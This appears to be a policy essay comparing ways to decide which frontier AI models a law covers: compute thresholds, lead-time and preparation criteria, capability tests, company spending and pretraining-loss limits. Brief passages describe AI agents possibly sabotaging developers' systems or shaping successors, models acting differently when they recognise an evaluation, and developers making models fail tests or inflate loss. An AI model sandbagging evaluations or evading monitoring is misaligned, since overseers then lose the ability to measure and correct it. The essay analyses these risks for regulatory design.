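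This was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a lower tier. It promised a replacement and issued guidance the same day on Huawei's AI chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and how to spot smuggling. The guidance set no new threshold for model weights. In January 2026 the department loosened chip controls further and began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Such sales would raise both A and h in the formula, and so shorten the lag.

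## Tying the threshold to threat scenarios and lead times

The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption made coverage depend partly on what adversaries could already get. A timeframe criterion extends that idea by basing a law's coverage on a length of time, such as how soon an adversary will match a model or how long defences take to build, instead of on a fixed number of operations.

### Denying a capability or preparing for it

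The lead-time form of a timeframe criterion covers a model only while adversaries could not match it within T months. Restrictions cost the developer money, and on this view they are worth it only if they keep a capability from adversaries for a useful length of time. The Diffusion Rule's exemption was close to this form with T set to zero.

The preparation form of the criterion covers models early enough for defences to be ready before the capability spreads. The law is then worth having because hospitals, software companies and vaccine makers need the warning.

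A legislator can convert either form into a number of operations. For the lead-time form,

threshold = F × r^(T − L)

F is the compute of today's largest frontier run, L is the adversary's lag in years, and r is the yearly growth factor of the adversary's effective compute (g × h in the earlier lag formula). The adversary can match a run of F / r^L today and a run of F × r^(T − L) in T years. The law does not cover models below that second level, because the adversary will be able to match them within T years.

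For the preparation form,

threshold = F / k^(D − L)

Here F is the compute of the first run to reach the dangerous capability, k is the factor by which the largest run grows each year, D is the number of years defences need, and L is the number of years from that first run until the capability is widely available. The warning has to come D − L years before the first run reaches the capability, and the largest run is smaller by a factor of k for each year before that.

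The table uses invented values of 10^27 FLOP for F, 6 months for T, 12 months for D, 6 for r and 4 for k. It uses the same value for the adversary lag and the time to wide availability.

| Lag | Lead-time threshold (FLOP) | Preparation threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.1 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 9 months | 6.4 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^26 |
| 6 months | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 3 months | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

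As the lag shrinks, the lead-time threshold rises and the preparation threshold falls. With a three-month lag, the lead-time threshold is above the compute used in the largest training run, so the law covers nobody. An official who learns that China has halved the gap therefore needs to know the law's purpose before deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. Current estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months, so the choice of purpose matters a great deal.

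The lead-time form is easy to abuse. Anyone who wants less regulation can say that adversaries will soon build the same model, and if officials accept a short enough estimate of the lag, the threshold covers no model. This argument is weak against duties that take almost no time, such as sending test results to a regulator, because they barely reduce a developer's lead regardless of what China does.

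The argument also treats the lag as something the US can't influence. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil and weaker models and algorithms to steal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US has room to slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. Parrack also considers how this could fail, for instance if China pooled its compute and American companies could not.

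Neither argument shows that slowing down has only minor downsides. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated compute, so a compute advantage may matter less than it seems to. Still, anyone who argues for removing a duty because the lag is short should have to show evidence that it is short. In the preparation form of the argument, a short lag is a reason to act sooner.

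### An illustration: six months' warning

As an illustration, suppose that defences against some attack take 12 months to prepare and that the capability spreads 6 months after frontier models first have it. Suppose also that compute for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler give for training compute since 2010.

Defenders already have 6 months between the first frontier model with the capability and its imitators. They need another 6, so a training run must cross the threshold 6 months before that frontier model arrives. The compute used in the largest run grows fourfold a year, which means it doubles in 6 months (4^0.5 = 2), so the threshold should be half the compute of the run that will reach the capability. If that run will use 10^27 FLOP, the threshold should be 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

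An error in the estimated growth rate would change the threshold only slightly. The threshold would be 58% of the dangerous run's compute with threefold growth and 45% with fivefold growth. The time needed to prepare defences has a larger effect. If they took 24 months, the threshold would have to be reached 18 months before the dangerous run, at one-eighth of its compute.

The size of the dangerous run, F, is by far the largest uncertainty. Suppose officials expect the capability at 10^27 FLOP and it arrives at 10^26. The largest run won't reach their threshold of 5 × 10^26 until about 14 months after the frontier has the capability, and 8 months after the capability has spread. A tenfold error in F shifts the timing by about 20 months, more than three times the warning that the calculation was supposed to provide. Officials should therefore choose a low estimate and attach only light duties,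 such as a report and a set of tests. Keeping the duties light sacrifices less than it might seem, because most of the defensive work falls on people other than the developer, and they need early notice from the law.

The European Commission wants to be notified of a model before pretraining starts, which also reduces the lead time the threshold has to provide. If training and testing take four months, notice of the dangerous run arrives four months early, and the threshold has to provide only the other two months. It could then be set at about 80% of that run's compute.

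The method also assumes that the most dangerous model is one of the largest, but the frontier Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP have put that in doubt.

### Adaptation buffers

The preparation form comes mainly from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences.

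Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. A government can monitor the few companies that can afford the most advanced models, but a fixed capability soon gets cheap. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Trying to permanently prevent a fixed capability from spreading would become more invasive and less effective, so Toner prefers to use the time before it spreads.

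Toner doesn't say how long a buffer is or should be, but suggests two ways to lengthen one. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can learn to forecast dangerous capabilities better, so that the work starts earlier. A compute threshold in the preparation form would help with the forecasting. Toner also admits that the buffer may prove too short, especially if several threats arrive together or if someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

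Heim and Koessler name two factors that determine how much time society needs. The threat landscape is the number of malicious actors and their ability and willingness to use AI. Societal vulnerability depends on how well society can deal with attacks, failures and emergencies, which requires competent, well-resourced and stable institutions. The threshold can rise if either factor improves, but Heim and Koessler don't convert the factors into months or operations. They say a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society fails to keep pace with growing capabilities, which is a rough version of the preparation form.

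*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, and urges governments to work on it alongside controls on models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that restricting models gives governments a few months at most, so they should put their effort into resilience, which helps against attacks from any source.

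But they also explain why governments have done so little of this. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a restriction needs only one executive order. This is a serious problem for the preparation form, because if nobody uses the buffer, D never gets shorter and officials can justify a low threshold indefinitely.

Delaying deployment can even do harm. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that if companies hold models back and the public later gets a large jump in capability, people may be less well adapted than if they had received each improvement as it came.

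### Biological weapons and the 10^23 line

Security planners start from a threat scenario. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes this as an account of how a threat might materialise and cause severe harm. For a biological attack, the scenario includes getting the materials and carrying out the laboratory work. Experts look for the obstacles that stop most people, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and ask whether a model removes them.

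Only the United States has enacted a compute threshold for a particular scenario. Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequence data (the letter codes of DNA, RNA and proteins) once their training passed 10^23 operations, one-thousandth of the order's general threshold.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the threshold made sense. A domain-specific threshold works only if more compute reliably means more risk in that domain, and if few enough developers cross it for a regulator to handle. They distinguish specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3. The specialised tools depend heavily on the quality of their data, and there is little research on how they improve with compute. The language models might suit a threshold better, though the evidence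 for this is scarce too.

The number of developers covered is also a problem. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a thousandfold reduction in the threshold brought in much smaller developers. At their prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, and 64 H100 chips at 40% utilisation would complete them in about 45 days. The threshold would therefore have covered university groups, though the reporting burden was tolerable.

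The lower threshold also missed one of the main routes to a biological attack. A chatbot trained mostly on ordinary text could guide a novice through laboratory work, but it would be subject only to the general threshold of 10^26. The lower threshold was better suited to models that help experts design something new.

The order's number did not account for time, but the preparation form fits biology best. Toner's examples of defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. Kapoor and Narayanan add tracking access to dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. Some of these take years. With the figures from the illustration, defences that need 24 months would put the threshold at one-eighth of the dangerous run's compute.

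For known pathogens, though, the warning has already come. In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A threshold set now cannot give earlier notice of that capability, but it could still give early notice of the next one, such as designing a new pathogen.

The lead-time form works badly here because the lag that matters for terrorist groups is the one between frontier and open-weight models. A law in this form would drop its duties a few months after frontier models reached the capability, while the vaccines were still in development.

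### Cyberattack

Defenders against cyberattacks can use the same models as the attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan compare language models to fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them for free. They still became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

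How long defence takes depends on who is defending. A large software company might patch a flaw within weeks, but schools, hospitals and power grids often lack the staff, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to be at real risk. Suppose a software company needs 3 months to prepare, a hospital system needs 24, and the capability spreads 6 months after it first appears in a frontier model. The trigger could then come 3 months after that first appearance for the company, but would have to come 18 months before it for the hospitals. A single cyber threshold has to be set for the slowest defender that society can't do without, which again means a low number.

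US policy sets a time limit for this scenario but no compute threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can start fixing their systems early. The draft order would have allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget.

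This is a mild version of the preparation form. If open-weight models match a new cyber capability after six months, a 30-day window lengthens the buffer to about seven months, plus the time that trusted partners have the model to themselves. The 90-day window in the draft would have lengthened it to about nine months. Either window is too short by itself if the slowest defenders need a year or more. *Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends making this kind of staged release standard, following the example of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to its Mythos model.

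In one respect, delaying public deployment matters more for cyberattack than for biology. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the balance between attack and defence is probably worse in biology, but a closed model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much. Refusing to look for software flaws hurts defenders as well as attackers, so giving selected users early access does more good in cybersecurity.

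### Loss of control

An AI system can escape its developer's control without an enemy's involvement, so the lead-time form gives absurd results for this threat. If a Chinese laboratory could match an American model within T months, the law would stop covering the American model, even though agents built on it would be as likely as before to sabotage their developer's systems. The lead-time form, like the Diffusion Rule's exemption, therefore suits export licences but not incident reports or safety tests.

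The preparation form can apply to accidents, where the defence is better oversight. Most published proposals that use a length of time are of this kind. They address the fear that AI models used for AI research will improve their successors faster than people can check them.

Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least X months earlier, with 9 months as their best guess. The delay would slow the feedback loop in which better models speed up research, and postpone when a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor's goals. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, the largest model from nine months ago used about 35% as much as the largest today. If better methods also make training 2.7 to 6 times more efficient each year,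 the gap in effective compute is between six and eleven times.

This rule has an advantage over a threshold set in operations because it needs no estimate of algorithmic efficiency. When progress speeds up, a nine-month-old model is further behind the newest ones, so the rule tightens automatically. But the rule is still a proxy for risk. Lifland and colleagues would ideally have outside assessors enforce a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, but they think this would take longer to prepare and be harder to run well.

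A California bill introduced in December 2026 uses the same idea. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would impose a "deployment lag" from April 1, 2027. For a set period after a frontier model's weights last changed, its developer could not use it to automate frontier AI research, but could still train it further, test it, sell access to it or run it for safety and security. The rule would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

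Starting the clock at the last change to the weights prevents a company from holding a base model for months, adding the dangerous skills in post-training, and then using it immediately.

Enforcement depends on knowing which model each computing job used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job's purpose, chip-hours and model. An auditor could then look for research jobs that used too new a model. Dean and Larsen concede that basic logs would not stop a company determined to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error in the accounts to about 6%.

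Another proposal, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives no number of months. It would require companies to release a model to the public before using it for their own AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that the incentives would be too perverse. For example, a company eager to use a model internally would have a reason to release it early, which would leave everyone else less time to adapt.

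Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that laboratories adopt common limits on pretraining loss and other measures. As Kaplan describes the idea, a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. A milestone suits this scenario better than a date because nobody knows how long adequate oversight will take to develop. Similarly, Toner excludes loss of control from the argument about buffers because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but not to machines more capable than themselves. The weakness of Pachocki's version is that each company would apply it individually, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to conclude that it has reached the milestone.

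### How US agencies intervened in 2026

US officials stepped in over particular models and findings several times in 2026, and never by way of a compute threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on June 9. Commerce Department agencies had tested it and approved the launch days before, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). On June 12, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced models, citing an undefined national security concern, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic cut off every customer, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

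The worry was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that rival models, including OpenAI's, had the same capability. If that is right, the order makes little sense as a way to deny anyone the capability, because a foreign user could turn to OpenAI. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick's letter relied on the emerging-technology powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

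Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a wide release on July 8, twelve days after the preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as voluntary. The June order says nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

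In the third case, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reportedly told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematical problems that protect encryption (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team in close contact with the agency. The NSA has disputed the reports of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

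Both forms of the timeframe criterion apply to the encryption case. Keeping the findings from China is meant to preserve lead time. The defence is to move the world's computers to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say their discoveries don't affect this newer encryption. The NSA published a warning and instructions for companies in early December, sooner than the laboratories had expected. But replacing encryption everywhere is slow, so under a preparation rule, the warning would have been due well before anyone came close to breaking the existing encryption.

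A training-compute threshold would not have helped with Fable or encryption. A jailbreak depends on a model's safeguards, and the progress on encryption was a research result that might become an attack if someone spent enough compute on the problem after training. An agency can use a threshold to decide which companies to watch, but not to predict what those companies will find.

### Secret evidence and inflated threats

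In a statement quoted by WDIV (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that it could not answer a concern that nobody had specified.

The complaint applies to any threshold based on classified evidence. A developer can check whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but it can't check an NSA benchmark it has never seen. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American order with the EU, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under published legal powers. The paper accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but objects that a few officials are deciding who may use the models on terms that outsiders can't see. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or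 pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly.

Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but asks Congress to pair that power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

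Some of the evidence has to stay secret, since a published method for breaking encryption or removing safeguards would help attackers. But that justifies hiding much less than the government has hidden. An agency could publish the threat scenario, the time it thinks defences need and the resulting rule, while keeping the test questions classified. It could also show the evidence to a judge and to cleared staff at the company. The June order already lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests Commerce could at least publish guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models share the problem.

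Agencies can also exaggerate threats. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the military push to adopt AI moves life-and-death decisions from legislatures to technologists, often in opaque and unaccountable ways. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes new restrictions to say where they would stop. Companies may also gain from the alarm. RUSI notes that being a trusted partner of the US government can help a laboratory win contracts and keep competitors out.

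A timeframe criterion offers some protection because it requires officials to predict dates. If an agency says a capability will spread within six months, anyone can check six months later whether an open-weight model has it. An agency whose predictions are repeatedly wrong should receive less deference. Each restriction could also lapse on the predicted date unless officials justify it again.

It is much harder to check how long defences need. An agency can always say that the country isn't ready, and a preparation threshold would then stay low however much progress defenders made. Congress could require the agency to list the defences it is waiting for and to report every few months on measures of progress, such as the share of hospitals that have replaced vulnerable software. If the list doesn't get shorter, either the threat was exaggerated or nobody is doing the work, and keeping the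 restriction is the wrong response either way.

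## Other triggers: capability, company size, spending and training loss

A timeframe criterion still has to be expressed as a number of operations, and the frontier Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP have made any such number harder to trust. Other proposals would decide coverage by what a model can do in tests, how much its developer spends, or how well the model predicts text after pretraining. We can compare these proposals by asking when a regulator can measure each quantity, what the measurement costs, how a developer could game it, and which dangerous models it misses.

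| Trigger | When a regulator can measure it | Cost of measuring | An easy way to game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Very low | Distil a stronger model | Models trained efficiently |
| Tested capability | Once a model exists | From a few dollars to millions | Make the model fail the test | Dangers nobody thought to test for |
| Research spending | Every year, from company accounts | Low | Move the spending to another firm | Small firms with dangerous models |
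| Pretraining loss | After pretraining, with a forecast before | Low | Make the model bad at rare text | Gains from reinforcement learning |

### Capability tests need something to test

Capability tests come closest to measuring risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes one for biological weapons in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without access to a model. The evaluators then measure how much access to the model raises the novices' success rate. Some developers have published frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards.

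Trials with people are slow and expensive. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, an evaluator needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 20 in each group, the typical result would be two successes without the model and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Automated tests cost far less. The UK's AI Security Institute paid at most about $85 for each long attempt to break into a simulated network.

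Nobody can run the expensive capability tests on every new model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published in the weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, bases its case for compute thresholds on this point. It focuses on "anticipated" risks, meaning dangerous abilities that models lack today but may soon acquire. These abilities should appear first in the most advanced models, which had so far consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Like Heim and Koessler, the essay therefore proposes using compute only to choose which models to test, and basing any restrictions on the test results.

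The essay adds that without that filter, every developer would have to pay for tests, and many start-ups would not survive the expense. To use invented figures, if a full set of tests costs $500,000 and developers release 2,000 models a year, testing them all costs $1 billion, while testing only the 30 largest costs $15 million. The essay rejects other filters, such as the number of users or the money spent on a model, because they track a model's performance less well than compute does and many of them can't be measured until after release.

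In 2026, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that a standard based on FLOP was the wrong one to pursue. Others who know the data closely agree at least in part. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Kaplan calls pretraining loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a personal capacity. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from getting more out of each operation, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

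Achiam's objection is convincing as a point about which models are most capable. It is a weaker argument against using compute as a first filter, because a filter has to work before anyone can test the model, and no rival measure is as easy to calculate in advance and check against chip records. Transformer's case has also weakened, because it assumed that the most advanced models would be the ones trained with the most compute.

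The essay did foresee trouble from reasoning models such as o1. One of its suggestions, which it calls "a bit of a fudge", was to cover any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. But a developer can't know whether its model is similar without testing it, and the filter was supposed to avoid that expense. To limit the expense, a regulator could ask developers well below the compute threshold for a few thousand dollars' worth of automated tests, and reserve the trials with people for models that do well. Transformer considers only a compute filter or full testing for everyone, but testing in these two stages would catch some of the models that compute misses.

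### Tests that stop being hard

Like a compute threshold, a capability threshold goes out of date, but it does so because models approach the test's maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when researchers published the test in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Gains were small after that, with GPT-4o scoring 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scoring 90.2% a year later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. A legal threshold of 90% would have separated GPT-4o from GPT-4.1, which scored only 1.5 points apart, and within about a year it would have covered nearly every serious model.

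Regulators can switch to harder tests only as long as somebody can write them. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some upper bound, and a hard test that the model fails is good evidence of that. Once models pass all the available tests, a pass no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a merely competent one. The post suggests using unsolved problems, but this may not work for long in mathematics, where AI has begun to solve famous open problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the skills needed for AI research, which METR studies, are getting harder to measure.

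A developer that wants a low score can get one by, for example, giving the model too little time or no tools. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as they improve, which would make low scores less reassuring for the most capable models, where they matter most.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and revise the definition over time. An agency that rewrites its tests every few months could keep up with AI progress better than a legislature. But a developer planning a training run would not know whether the finished model would meet the definition. The definition would therefore suit duties that begin after testing, such as limits on release.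 Duties that have to begin earlier, such as protecting the weights against theft during training, need a trigger that developers can check before those duties begin.

### Regulating the company

Caputo (2025) warns that rules built on pretraining weaken as companies find their gains elsewhere.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The law would apply to a company based on how much it spends on AI research and development.

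A spending test can cover a company whose models all fall below a compute threshold. If a company trains five models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, none of them crosses a threshold of 10^25, though together they used 4.5 × 10^25. A spending test also applies whether a gain came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or failed experiments, because all of them cost money. Many of the things a regulator worries about are also properties of the company. Weak security puts every model it owns at risk, and an unreleased model that helps with research inside the company may be the most dangerous of all.

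Measuring spending costs little because companies already keep accounts, and it can be done fairly early, without the delay in SB 53's revenue test. But what counts as AI research is open to argument. A company could book a training run as product development, or pay a separate firm to carry it out. A law therefore needs rules on affiliates and contractors, and it must give someone the power to inspect companies' accounts.

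A $1 billion spending trigger would miss a small firm with a dangerous model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a company could pay for about 140 training runs of 10^25 FLOP before reaching $1 billion. Another could spend a few million dollars making an open-weight model good at virology. Neither company would have any duties under the trigger, whatever its model could do.

How well a spending test works depends on the law's purpose. New capabilities will probably appear first at the companies that spend the most, because they can afford the experiments, so the test gives regulators decent warning of them. It gives almost no control over the spread of existing capabilities, because reproducing a capability takes much less money than developing it first. A legislature could partly address this weakness by requiring every developer, whatever its size, to report any model that reaches a named dangerous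 capability. This would cost the vast majority of firms nothing, but it would depend on small developers testing their models and reporting the results honestly.

Covering companies also makes it easier to regulate them as a group. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation whose rules have the force of law for all frontier developers. A company could appeal the organisation's decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The US executive branch is considering such a body, which would still need a definition of "frontier developer" to determine which companies must follow its rules.

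### A shared limit on training loss

Pachocki's November 2026 proposal goes back to the model, but measures how well it has learned to predict instead of how many operations that took. The quantity is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Perplexity itself is

perplexity = e^loss

and gives a sense of how uncertain the model is. A loss of 0.76 means a perplexity of about 2.1, so on average the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between roughly two equally likely ones.

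According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

The proposal is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Each limit would be a floor on loss, because lower loss means a better model. Developers would not go below it until they reached a milestone in monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The industry would then agree on the next limit.

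A trigger based on loss avoids much of the drift that undermines fixed compute thresholds. If better data lets a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a third of the operations, the model could fall below a compute threshold but would still trigger a loss limit. Measuring loss also takes little compute. Running a 400-billion-parameter model over 10 million tokens of test text takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly 20 minutes on 16 H100-class chips. Nobody knows the exact loss until pretraining ends, but developers can forecast it from smaller runs.

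### What OpenAI's curve shows

The urgency of such a limit depends on how fast loss is falling. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, which is very little time to invent a new way of monitoring AI systems.

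The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data is small. He also mentions that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

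The catch-up explanation seems plausible, and it also complicates Caputo's warning. Progress in pretraining had stalled at one leading company for a couple of years, but further gains were still possible.

Loss and tested capability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely moving. In 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the loss data broke from its trend while two capability indices, Epoch AI's and another called MCI, did not. To explain the gap, three METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A regulator who tracked only loss or only the indices would have missed one of these changes.

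### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

Published training losses are not comparable across developers, so they can't be used to set a common limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the model is no better.

Suppose Company A's model splits a 100-word passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, while Company B's model splits it into 180 tokens with an average loss of 0.58. Both losses total about 104, so the models predict the passage equally well, but under a limit of 0.70 only Company B would have to stop. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the passage fixes this. OpenAI staff told Davidmanheim that such an adjustment was not hard, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training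 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared test set. The test text would have to stay secret, since a model that had seen it in training would score too well.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomes the proposal but sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

The most damaging objection to a training-loss threshold is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) explains, a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

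Kaplan also objects that a developer can make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that can never write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to text that occurs, but it could still be extremely capable. Subtler versions would be harder to spot. Suppose a developer trains its model to give a probability of one in ten billion to certain rare tokens that make up 0.1% of the test text. The loss on each of those tokens would be about 23, which would raise the average loss by about 0.022 and cancel a year of progress at OpenAI's pre-2026 rate. Doing the same to about 0.4% of the text would raise a model's loss from 0.68 back to 0.76.

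Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate than pretraining loss, while Kaplan says gaming a capability index costs more than gaming loss. Kaplan is probably right about a developer that cheats on purpose, because customers look at capability scores and not at loss, so a company that lowers its scores loses sales. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out whatever the company had hidden. Even then, honest choices can be hard to tell from evasion. For example, some developers may have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which changes what its loss means.

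Finally, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of environments, or practice tasks, for this stage of training, and 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. If someone steals the methods or the limit ends, progress jumps.

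Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as one part of a larger set of rules, with a reasonable third party to judge compliance. Pachocki's post does not provide for such a third party. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

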